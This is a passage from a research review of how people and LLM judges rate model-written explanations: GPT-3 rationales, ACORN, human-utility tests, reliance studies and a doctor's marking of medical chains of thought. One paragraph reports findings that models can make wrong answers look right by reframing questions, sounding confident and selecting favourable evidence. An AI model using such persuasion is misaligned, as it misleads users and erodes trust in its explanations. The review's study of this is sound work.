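| Factuality | The same question | Generally false, sometimes or partly true, generally true | 0.17 |
| Grammar | Is this statement grammatical? | Yes, no | 0.31 |
| New information | Does the explanation add facts or reasoning that the question and answer lack? | Yes, no | 0.05 |
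| Support for the label (the gold answer) | Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? | Yes, no | 0.22 |
| Amount of information | How much information does it have to justify the answer? | Not enough, enough, too much | 0.16 |
| Acceptability | Is the explanation acceptable? | Yes, no | – |

Zelikman and colleagues found that the sentence about James and heights lacked generality. The question about new information tests for circular explanations, which Wiegreffe and colleagues note can be valid without being useful.

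For CommonsenseQA, workers answered the question about support only if they had found new information, and the question about amount only if that information was relevant. A circular explanation therefore received no score for support. For SNLI, workers always answered the question about support.

On the yes-or-no criteria, a yes counts as 1 and a no as −1, so an average of 0.1 means about 55% of the answers were yes. GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA averaged 1.0 for grammar and 0.9 for generality, but only 0.1 for new information. ECQA's averaged 0.1 for grammar and 0.6 for new information. GPT-3's explanations scored higher for acceptability, with 0.5 against 0.1 for ECQA and −0.9 for CoS-E. Raters tended to think ECQA's explanations gave too much information, perhaps because much of it argued against answer options they couldn't see. On SNLI, the human explanations scored much higher,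 with 0.7 for acceptability against 0.0 for GPT-3's.

### Why new information counted for so little

The correlations in the table are all weak, and the one for new information is close to zero. For several reasons, this may not mean that people hardly care whether an explanation tells them anything new.

The calculation pooled two sets of explanations by GPT-3 and three by people. The sets differed greatly in quality, which affects the correlations. CoS-E had by far the worst grammar and the lowest acceptability, which links the two criteria regardless of what individual raters cared about. ECQA had the most new information but middling acceptability. Across the five sets' average scores, acceptability correlates at about 0.8 with grammar and about 0.1 with new information. Five points are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the ranking of criteria depends heavily on which datasets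 were pooled.

Raters also disagreed about what counts as new. For GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.09, barely above chance. In the sentence about applying for a job, for example, one rater might count "a positive outcome" as new information, and another might think it adds nothing. Acceptability ratings came from a separate run of the study, so different people may have judged whether an explanation was acceptable and whether it was informative. Unreliable ratings by different people will correlate weakly even if the two qualities are closely related.

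The questions themselves may be part of the reason. Adults need little explanation of why people apply for jobs, and when the right answer is already on the screen, they may accept a grammatical restatement of it. A reader who didn't know the answer might be less satisfied.

The figure for amount of information also needs care. A rank correlation suits this criterion poorly, because the best answer is the middle one.

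### How far raters agreed

Agreement was low on other criteria too. Alpha was −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, largely because nearly every answer was yes. But the answers about new information split almost evenly, so the low alpha there reflects real disagreement. For e-SNLI's human explanations, alpha was −0.14 for new information and −0.12 for support for the label.

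Agreement was higher on acceptability, at 0.28 for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations and 0.52 for its SNLI ones. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers replaced a worker's ratings if removing them raised agreement substantially. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual standards.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that some variation of this kind is legitimate because people explain the same decision in different ways, especially when the task is subjective. If so, a majority verdict can hide a reasonable minority view. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that their raters came mainly from Western, English-speaking countries and that other groups might judge differently.

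### A filter trained on human verdicts

All three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the SNLI ones. At least two of the three accepted it for 77.9% and 51.0%. GPT-3 produced these explanations by choosing the most probable next word at every step.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more explanations per question, with some randomness in the choice of words. These were worse on average. Raters unanimously accepted only 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI. But the chance that raters would unanimously accept at least one of the five explanations rose to 79.5% for CommonsenseQA and 51.2% for SNLI, so GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation even though it couldn't identify which one it was.

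The researchers therefore trained a smaller model to select explanations. For each task, crowdworkers gave yes-or-no judgments on about 5,000 explanations, with three judgments per explanation. The model learned to predict these judgments from the question, the gold answer and the explanation. Crowdworkers now judged explanations instead of writing them, which is quicker and makes unreliable work easier to detect.

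On CommonsenseQA, the filter chose a unanimously accepted explanation for 59.9% of the questions, compared with 30.6% for choosing at random and 52.0% for choosing the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. On SNLI, the figures were 38.7%, 14.7% and 32.0%. A version of the filter that was given the explanation without the question or answer still reached 47.3% on CommonsenseQA and 30.9% on SNLI, so some of what raters approve of must be visible in the explanation alone.

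Where the filter selected a different explanation from GPT-3's first attempt, raters scored the selected one on the seven criteria. On CommonsenseQA, the score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, support for the label from 0.5 to 0.9, and acceptability from 0.3 to 0.6. Grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8, and factuality fell slightly. On SNLI, the gains and the drop in grammar were similar.

These results are some evidence that raters care about new information. The filter was trained only on acceptability judgments, and the explanations it selected were much more informative and less grammatical. However, explanations generated with some randomness may contain more new information even without filtering, so the filter may not account for all of the increase in informativeness.

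In new head-to-head comparisons, raters preferred the filtered explanations to CoS-E by 93.5% to 2.9% and to ECQA by 70.1% to 19.9%, but slightly preferred e-SNLI, by 49.9% to 43.2%. Alpha for the ECQA comparison was only 0.05, so although raters clearly favoured GPT-3 overall, they hardly agreed on which questions it had explained better. The filter was also trained on judgments from the same kind of worker who rated the results, so the gain shows that it selected explanations such workers like.

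### Explaining answers GPT-3 had not chosen

Wiegreffe and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 could explain answers it would not have given. They removed the explanations from the prompt and had the model answer the test questions itself. It got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. They then split the existing ratings by whether GPT-3 had chosen the gold answer.

For CommonsenseQA, average acceptability was 0.5 whether or not GPT-3 had chosen the gold answer. For SNLI, it was −0.1 when GPT-3 had chosen the gold answer and 0.1 when it hadn't. A reader could not have told from these scores which answers the model would have given.

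Ratings on individual criteria differed more between answers that GPT-3 had chosen and answers that it hadn't. On CommonsenseQA, support for the label averaged 0.7 for chosen answers and 0.3 for the others, and factuality averaged 0.9 and 0.7. Both differences were statistically significant. On SNLI, support was lower for the chosen answers, at −0.2 against 0.1. The individual criteria therefore showed a difference that was not visible in the overall verdict, but it would not reliably identify the model's own answers.

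An explanation for an answer that GPT-3 did not choose can't describe how GPT-3 chose it. Raters accepted these explanations as readily as those for GPT-3's own answers, so their acceptance is not evidence of faithfulness. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-3's explanations for its own answers were unfaithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations were not reliable enough for real use. They suggest that GPT-3 may have encoded facts supporting several options, and that the method used to extract its answer may not have elicited them.

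The experiment also leaves out explanations of wrong answers, since raters saw only gold ones. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that models can make wrong answers look right to both people and LLM judges by reframing the question, sounding more confident and selecting favourable evidence. When Palta and colleagues showed people GPT-4o's arguments against the right answers to commonsense questions, those answers' average plausibility ratings fell by 1.39 and 1.08 points out of five on the two datasets. In a user study for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more willing to accept a model's answers, correct or not.

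### The criteria in later studies

*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept grammar, factuality and new information and added sufficiency and conciseness. On ECQA's questions, a prompted model's explanations scored close to human ones on grammar (2.88 against 2.99) but far lower on sufficiency (2.02 against 2.83) and conciseness (1.73 against 2.60).

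*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar list of criteria on a larger scale. The researchers collected 3,500 explanations, written by people and by GPT-3.5, for CommonsenseQA and for a test about everyday causes and effects. They chose 28 workers from about 700 applicants, and five of them rated each explanation on eight criteria. Workers gave an overall rating of one to five stars and picked the answer that the explanation supported. They also judged whether it was well written, relevant, factual and informative, whether it contained anything unnecessary, and whether it showed the difference between the answer options.

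The last of these replaces an opinion with a choice that researchers can check. Its alpha, 0.87, was the highest of the eight. Brassard and colleagues treat a mismatch between the supported answer and the model's answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. A match is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since GPT-3 could write acceptable support for answers it had not chosen.

New information went from the weakest predictor to the strongest when Brassard and colleagues trained a model to predict the overall rating from the other criteria. It accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, compared with 20% for factuality, 9% for unnecessary information, 7% for good writing and only 2% for support for the right answer. The 2% doesn't make support unimportant, because it overlaps with new information. An explanation that supports no answer can't contain much new information in support of one, so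 the model needed only one of the two criteria.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the change. Workers in ACORN rated how much new information the explanation gave to support the answer, on four levels from none to ample. This question combines two of the earlier criteria. Workers also agreed more often, with an alpha of 0.44. Because each worker gave all eight ratings, a good general impression could have raised several of them at once, although the instructions encouraged workers to treat the overall rating as independent. The correlation of 0.05 in the earlier study therefore seems to reflect its design more than what people value.

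ACORN also allows a rough test of how grammar relates to overall ratings. Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 improve the fluency of some CoS-E explanations without giving it the question. Raters called 34% of the 500 originals well written, compared with 72% of the 250 rewritten versions, but the average overall rating rose only from 1.89 to 2.06, so better grammar did little for explanations that lacked content.

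ECQA's explanations averaged 3.05 stars in ACORN, against 3.20 for GPT-3.5's, even though raters could see the other options, which should have helped ECQA. ECQA's explanations had more new information, and 96% of them contrasted the options, compared with 1% of GPT-3.5's. But raters considered only 57% of ECQA's explanations well written, against 97% of GPT-3.5's. Grammar alone could not make up for CoS-E's other weaknesses, but poor writing may still have lowered ECQA's ratings.

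### Language models as raters

ACORN was mainly meant to test whether an LLM judge could replace people. When GPT-4o replaced one of the five raters at random, average agreement stayed about the same (0.59 compared with 0.57). Its correlation with the majority verdict varied by criterion. It was 0.90 for whether an explanation contrasted the options, 0.71 for new information, and only 0.46 for unnecessary information.

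Adding a model was also less useful than adding another person. The verdict of two people plus a model correlated at 0.83 with the original five-person verdict, compared with 0.89 for three people. With three or more people, adding a model made no real difference or did harm. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

The models in ACORN are now old, but judging brevity is still difficult. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), LLM judges largely agreed with people on whether an explanation of a software failure gave the cause and a way to act on it. They agreed less well on brevity, on which the human raters were never unanimous. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger models' ratings are closer to human ratings, and that people and models both tend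 to rate longer explanations higher. An LLM judge that shares people's preference for longer explanations won't correct for that preference.

Judges can also disagree with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges agreed closely on how trustworthy explanations were, while a third's scores correlated with neither. No judge's scores correlated significantly with the results of a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = .10), which implies only about 12 data points, and a correlation of that size would be significant in a larger sample. Palta and colleagues found that the same arguments for right answers that had lowered people's ratings raised the ratings given by language models.

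### Attributes behind preference in maths and logic

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, used existing human preferences. They selected mainly maths and logic questions, 1,367 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and choose the better one, and 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with similar human choices. They scored the responses on twelve attributes, trained a model to predict people's choices from the scores, and used a method called SHAP to work out how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

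Three language models scored the responses, and people scored a random sample. This gave eight lists of the five most influential attributes, one for each scorer and dataset. Correctness is in all eight lists, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Li and colleagues name these three as the most predictive. Informativeness is also in seven lists, but in two of them a higher score made people less likely to prefer the response. Grammar is in none. It is unlikely to have decided many comparisons, because modern chatbots rarely write ungrammatical sentences, whereas the pool that Wiegreffe and colleagues used included ungrammatical explanations from CoS-E.

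Correctness here covers both the final answer and the steps. Wiegreffe and colleagues fixed the answer, so their raters compared only the reasons. In Chatbot Arena, two responses to a maths problem can end in different answers, and a user who picks the correct one may have paid little attention to the reasoning. The finding therefore applies to whole responses, and the value people place on correct reasoning alone could be higher or lower.

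Three of the paper's first authors gave the human scores, and they did not measure how closely they agreed. They may be good judges of maths, but they chose the attributes and knew what the study was about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied group would give stronger evidence, and that other attributes might matter more for commonsense questions.

*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) provides some support from a different field. In that study, 14 people chose between ChatGPT's explanations of software and manually written ones, and gave their reasons. They most often cited correctness and relevance, but they agreed very little on which explanation was better (kappa = 0.16).

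Raters can reward correctness only if they can recognize it. Most people can check a commonsense explanation, and the three authors could check a line of algebra. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that in medicine, someone without training may find technical terms convincing where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning.

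## Whether a rationale helps a reader answer the question

Most raters in the studies so far gave opinions about rationales. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how rationales affected people's answers. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's rationale and then answered again. The models are long out of date, but later studies use the same before-and-after design.

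### Three outcomes

Let y be the gold answer, y_h the reader's first answer and y_hr the reader's answer after seeing the rationale. Joshi and colleagues define the human utility of the rationale as follows:

- Useful: y_h ≠ y and y_hr = y
- Not useful: y_hr ≠ y
- Unsure: y_h = y and y_hr = y

Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer at each stage.

One question asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The gold answer is yes. GPT-3-era models were unreliable on dates, and the rationale put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s (it flourished in the 1920s) and Capone's birth in 1888 (he was born in 1899). Most readers answered no before reading the rationale and yes afterwards, so it counts as useful. However, they reached the right answer from two false statements, which they may have gone on believing.

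Another question was whether a sea turtle can play tennis with a racket. The rationale was that sea turtles can't swim well under water, which is false, and that rackets are designed for land animals such as humans. Readers knew the answer was no both before and after reading the rationale, so the outcome is "unsure."

The measure would have been of little use on CommonsenseQA, because people already answered those questions better than the models did and most rationales would have fallen into the unsure category. Joshi and colleagues wanted questions for which a model might supply knowledge that the reader lacked, with little room for subjective answers and plenty of human-written rationales for training. They chose OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, and some are still open to argument. One asks whether the gods Apollo and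 Baldur share similar interests, and the gold answer is yes. The rationale described Apollo as god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as god of light and peace, and after reading it, people answered no.

### Few rationales corrected a wrong answer

To generate the rationales, the researchers prompted GPT-3 with six worked examples and fine-tuned two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large.

| Rationales | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
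|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, all models | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| StrategyQA, T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| StrategyQA, T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenBookQA, all models | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

T5-Large was the most accurate model on StrategyQA but wrote the least useful rationales. It answered 67.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for GPT-3, yet readers ended up with the wrong answer far more often after reading its rationales than after reading GPT-3's.

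Across all three models, a model's accuracy on a question was almost unrelated to the usefulness of its rationale. The researchers measured this with Theil's U, which ranges from 0, when knowing one category gives no information about another, to 1, when it fully determines the other. It was 0.036 for StrategyQA and 0.022 for OpenBookQA. Usefulness was also almost unrelated to how similar the rationale was to the human-written one, as scored automatically. The correlation ratio, which also ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.041 for StrategyQA and 0.055 for OpenBookQA. Selecting rationales by whether the model's answer is right, as STaR does, would therefore be a poor way to find the ones that help people, at least with these models.

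### What the three categories hide

There are four possible combinations of first and second answers, but only three categories.

| First answer | Second answer | Category | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful | The rationale helped |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not useful | The rationale made no difference |
| Right | Wrong | Not useful | The rationale misled the reader |
| Right | Right | Unsure | None, or more confidence or better reasons |

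Because the two middle rows are merged, we can't tell whether the rationales raised or lowered accuracy overall. For 65.0% of the StrategyQA rationales, the majority was right after reading (17.8% useful plus 47.2% unsure). Before reading, it was right on those 47.2% plus an unknown share, m, where it switched to a wrong answer after reading. The change in accuracy is therefore 17.8 − m percentage points. Since m could be anything from 0 to 35.0, the change could be anywhere from a gain of 17.8 points to a loss of 17.2. On OpenBookQA, the range is from a gain of 15.3 points to a loss of 39.6.

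The same gap affects the 18% figure for usefulness. A rationale can only correct a reader who starts out wrong. If the StrategyQA rationales misled nobody, readers started out wrong in 52.8% of cases, and the rationales corrected about a third of those mistakes. If they misled some readers, they corrected a larger share of the mistakes. The 18% figure understates how well the rationales corrected mistakes, because the total includes many questions that readers could already answer.

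Conversely, rationales in the unsure category may have helped readers, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who guessed yes and then learned why the answer is yes has gained something. A confidence rating at each stage would have captured some of these gains.

Majority voting makes the outcomes even less precise. If the number of readers who answer correctly rises from two of five to three after they see the rationale, the rationale counts as useful. If it rises from three to five, the outcome is unsure, even though the gain is larger. Close votes were probably common, since agreement on the first answers to StrategyQA was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18).

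There is also no control group of people who answered twice without seeing an explanation. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who abandons a wrong answer gets the right one, whatever the reason. The instructions may also have encouraged people to change their answers. Workers were told to use the explanation, and one sample response switches from no to yes because of the explanation's claim that surgery can help people find meaning in their lives.

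### Which properties went with a right answer

Five workers judged whether each StrategyQA rationale had eight properties. Grammaticality, validity (factual accuracy) and novelty (new information) are much the same as three of the seven criteria used for GPT-3's explanations. The other five properties were:

- Association: the rationale supports the answer the model gave.
- Contrast: it distinguishes that answer from the alternative.
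- Leakage: it gives the answer away directly.
- Coherence: it contains no irrelevant invented material.
- Conciseness: it contains no relevant but redundant material.

The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for some questions being easier than others. It included each property and every pair of properties, and adjusted for the question, the model that wrote the rationale and whether the reader was right at first. The outcome was whether the reader was right after seeing the rationale. This differs from usefulness because it also counts readers who were right both before and after.

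No single property made much difference. Converted from log odds to probabilities, the estimated chance of a right answer was about 37% for concise rationales and 33% for the others. It was about 33% for rationales with new information and 37% for those without, although the paper's abstract names both conciseness and novelty as correlates of usefulness. Novelty appeared more helpful in combination with other properties. The pair with the largest positive estimate was grammaticality and leakage, which makes sense because a rationale that leaks the answer lets the reader answer correctly without relying on the reasoning. But the reported standard deviation for that pair (0.55) was more than twice the estimate (0.226), and the estimates for the other leading pairs were also very uncertain.

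Association made almost no difference (34.7% with it and 34.9% without). The three models answered between 33% and 43% of StrategyQA questions incorrectly, and a rationale that strongly supports a wrong answer will lead readers to that answer. This harm can cancel out the benefit of strong support for correct answers. The problem doesn't arise when raters see the gold answer next to the rationale, as in the studies of STaR and GPT-3.

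When a rationale had every property except coherence and association, the estimated chance of a right answer was about 53%, compared with 33% for a rationale with none of the eight properties. Joshi and colleagues conclude that readers can generally ignore invented material if it is irrelevant to the question. However, the property ratings are a weak basis for firm conclusions because average agreement between raters was 0.17 to 0.27, depending on who or what had written the rationale.

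### Using the rationale on a new question

A reader who has learned something from a rationale should be able to use it elsewhere. To test this, the researchers had GPT-3 write new questions of three kinds, which crowdworkers checked:

- Rephrased: "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes a question about whether his name was derived from his father.
- Counterfactual: a question about whether the Moscow Kremlin fits inside Disneyland becomes one about whether the Kremlin is bigger, which reverses the answer.
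- Similar reasoning: a question about whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health becomes one about oranges.

People answered the new question before and after reading the rationale for the original question. Useful rationales helped them, but "not useful" ones often made them less accurate, so at least some of these must have been misleading.

Readers answered 72.3% of the rephrased questions correctly with useful rationales, compared with 24.3% with rationales that were not useful. This comparison is nearly circular, because the researchers had sorted the rationales by how readers answered almost the same question. Questions with similar reasoning are a better test of learning, but on those readers scored just 45.7% with useful rationales and 38.5% with the others. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

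GEN-U is an automatic score based on this test, with language models in place of readers. One model answers the new questions without the rationale and another answers them with it. Each question then receives a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if it is right both times
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale

A rationale's GEN-U is its most common score across the new questions. A score of −1, like the label "not useful", covers both misleading and ineffective rationales. GEN-U, with a Theil's U of 0.227, was still more strongly associated with human utility than the model's accuracy was.

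The researchers then used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large further. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. On the 458-question test set, that is nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that left readers with a wrong answer. The model also answered about nine fewer questions correctly. The paper reports no significance test, and changes this small could easily be due to chance.

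### Before-and-after tests with newer models

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the design. In the study, 204 people recruited online each answered 15 reasoning questions. After each answer, they saw a rationale by GPT-5.4 and answered the question again. Ten of the rationales supported the right answer and five supported a wrong one, and none came with a separate recommendation. Some participants read the rationales as text, while others saw the same content as diagrams of linked statements.

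Wang and colleagues reported separately how often people followed a wrong rationale, how often they rejected a right one, and how often they overcame a wrong one by choosing the right answer anyway. On logic puzzles written in words, people who saw diagrams followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often and overcame them 13 points more often. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw diagrams overcame wrong rationales 23 points less often.

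People were less satisfied with diagrams on the word puzzles, where diagrams helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where they did harm. Asking people only which format they liked would therefore have favored the worse one for both kinds of puzzle. However, the rates depend only on the final answer, so they don't show how many people changed their minds because of the rationale. Everyone also saw a rationale, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

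A rationale usually reveals the model's answer, so readers may respond to the answer and ignore the reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately. Twenty-seven master's students answered visual pattern puzzles alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. The results combine written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heatmaps from another model, and a sample this small could miss a modest benefit from explanations.

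Explanations did help in a separate study by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Different groups of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers either alone or with explanations, and the researchers chose questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. Students with explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those with answers alone. They accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Because the reasoning in an LSAT question is in words, readers can compare an explanation with the text, which is harder with a visual pattern, but the two studies also used different models and different people. *LLM4Trust* (2026) had 20 volunteers judge how far one member of an online network trusted another. They saw each question with and without a model's reasoning,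 with its final answer hidden, and the reasoning raised their accuracy by about 29%.

Other studies have found that explanations make people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the model was wrong. If those effects held regardless of how often the model was right, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 30% of the time. Average accuracy could therefore improve even if explanations misled people when the model was wrong.

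Showing arguments on both sides may reduce this harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high-school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Those who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% and 58%, and those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% and 47%. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the differences for wrong answers amount to a handful of judgements. Arguments on both sides were less helpful for the commonsense questions that Palta and colleagues used, where they lowered the average plausibility rating of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points on the two datasets and barely changed the ratings of wrong ones.

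Some researchers now separately count the outcomes that the label "not useful" combines. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, measures how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by teams of experienced trivia players, who answered, saw two AI answers with explanations, and answered again. The teams missed a chance to correct themselves 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made them 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. These players knew the game well and could discuss each answer with teammates, so people without those advantages might be easier to mislead.

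The design can also test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question.

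People can learn to discount a bad source, but they may need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-choice questions, discussed some of them with a model that argued for one side, and answered again. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%. The model could respond to objections in these conversations, which were much more persuasive than a fixed hint that only named an answer.

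## A doctor marks the reasoning in exam answers

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) used an expert because few crowdworkers could check a medical claim. Christoffer Egeberg Hother, a co-author from the clinical immunology department of Copenhagen University Hospital, read 50 chains of thought that a model had written for US medical licensing questions. He marked what was right and what was wrong in each one.

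The model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Each question described a patient and offered four options. InstructGPT answered about 46% correctly, below the passing score of about 60%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86%. In *OpenMedEval*, a later test of 172 open models, models trained to reason beat general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 percentage points. The error rates below are therefore out of date, but the marking scheme works for any model.

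InstructGPT answered in two stages. It first wrote its reasoning in response to a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." Four other versions of this prompt used medical wording, and one of them asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A second prompt then made the model choose a letter from A to D, whether or not its reasoning had reached a conclusion.

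### Six marks for three skills

Liévin and colleagues assumed that answering a medical question requires three skills: understanding the question, recalling knowledge it doesn't contain, and reasoning from both. For each skill, Hother looked for evidence of success and of failure, and recorded either if it appeared at least once.

| Pattern | Right answer (16 texts) | Wrong answer (34 texts) | All (50 texts) |
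|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 94% (15) | 59% (20) | 70% (35) |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 87% (14) | 65% (22) | 72% (36) |
| Correct reading comprehension | 100% (16) | 85% (29) | 90% (45) |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 12% (2) | 86% (29) | 62% (31) |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 25% (4) | 74% (25) | 58% (29) |
| Incorrect reading comprehension | 6% (1) | 50% (17) | 36% (18) |

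The percentages are those in the paper, which rounds 29 of 34 to 85% in one row and 86% in another.

The marks for success and failure are independent, so one text can receive both for the same skill. Of the 34 texts with wrong answers, 20 had a correct reasoning step and 29 had an incorrect one, so at least 15 had both. By the same arithmetic, at least 13 had both correct recall and a gap or mistake in knowledge.

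The marks do not show how much of a text was sound or whether a mistake affected the answer. One correct step among ten bad ones gets the same mark as ten correct steps, and a longer text has more chances to get every mark.

### What a justification score would hide

A rater who judges only how well a text supports its answer gives one overall verdict. That verdict could hide that about two-thirds of the texts with wrong answers recalled some medical knowledge correctly. It could also hide errors in texts with right answers. Of those 16 texts, four had faulty or insufficient knowledge, two had a bad reasoning step and one had a misreading. Because these faults may overlap, between four and seven of the 16 texts had at least one.

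In an example from outside the marked set, the model correctly chose "missense mutation" as the cause of a six-year-old boy's illness but failed to diagnose the illness correctly as sickle cell disease. Many diseases result from missense mutations, so a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right option. The answer would count as correct on an exam, but a doctor who relied on the text would treat the wrong condition.

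Hother also found that 47% of the texts with wrong answers (16 of 34) were inconclusive, meaning the model hadn't narrowed the options to one. The prompt for a letter forced it to choose anyway. Liévin and colleagues suspect that it then defaulted to certain letters, since it chose A and D more often than they were correct. In such cases the reasoning doesn't support the answer, and there may be no medical reason for the choice.

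### One question, three chains of thought

One of the marked questions was about a nine-year-old boy with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Three days after chemotherapy he had a fever and neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. His cancer cells carried an abnormality called t(9;22), in which chromosomes 9 and 22 have exchanged material. The question asked which factor most strongly indicated a poor prognosis, and the options were his age, his cytogenetics (the state of the chromosomes), the fever and neutropenia, and his initial presentation. The gold answer is cytogenetics. Three of the prompts led to these texts:

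- **Inductive reasoning:** the model noted that children generally do better than adults and that this abnormality goes with a poor prognosis. It then wrote that all the factors indicated a poor prognosis, and answered "cytogenetics".
- **Medical expert:** the model listed the facts correctly, stated that children under ten are much more likely to relapse, and answered "age".
- **Differential diagnosis:** the model listed the facts correctly and described age, cytogenetics and initial presentation as risk factors for infection. From this it concluded that age most strongly indicated a poor prognosis.

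The text with the right answer includes the key fact, but it contradicts itself about age and gives no reason why the chromosomes matter more than the other factors. A rater asked only whether it justifies "cytogenetics" could reasonably accept it.

Both texts give the same wrong answer, but their main faults differ. The "medical expert" text relies on a false claim, since children between one and nine generally have a better outlook with this disease than older children. If the claim were true, "age" would be a sensible answer. The conclusion of the "differential diagnosis" text would not follow even if every statement in it were true, because a risk factor for infection need not be what most worsens the outlook for leukaemia.

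A textbook passage could correct the false claim about relapse but would not repair the faulty inference. Liévin and colleagues used a simple keyword search to find Wikipedia passages and added them to the prompts. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3% when the model answered directly, and from an average of 46.1% to 46.4% when it reasoned first. Better sources or a better search might have helped more.

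The paper notes that knowledge and reasoning are often entangled, so a highlighted passage may not belong to a single category. In another example, a prompt asked for Bayesian reasoning about a baby with a fever and then a rash. The model gave four diseases equal starting probabilities, made up a likelihood for each, multiplied correctly and chose roseola, the right answer. The made-up likelihoods could count as faulty knowledge or faulty reasoning. The products also add up to 13/32 instead of 1, so the model was wrong to treat them as final probabilities.

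### How far the percentages can be trusted

With only 16 right answers, the percentages in that column are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 38% for incorrect reasoning steps (2 of 16) and about 7% to 52% for faulty knowledge (4 of 16). These intervals are valid only if the texts are independent, and they may not be. The 30 marked texts printed in the paper appear to cover only ten questions, three per question, and a question on an unfamiliar disease could produce the same mistake in all three.

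The sample also had fewer right answers than the full test, 32% compared with about 46%, so the last column of the table makes the model's reasoning look worse than it usually is. Weighting the other two columns by the model's usual accuracy gives an incorrect reasoning step in about 52% of texts instead of 62%, and a correct one in about 75% instead of 70%.

Hother, an author of the paper, did all the marking, so nobody can calculate inter-annotator agreement. The paper doesn't report whether he knew the gold answers while marking. If he did, he would probably have looked harder for mistakes in the reasoning behind wrong answers, which would have widened the gap between the two columns.

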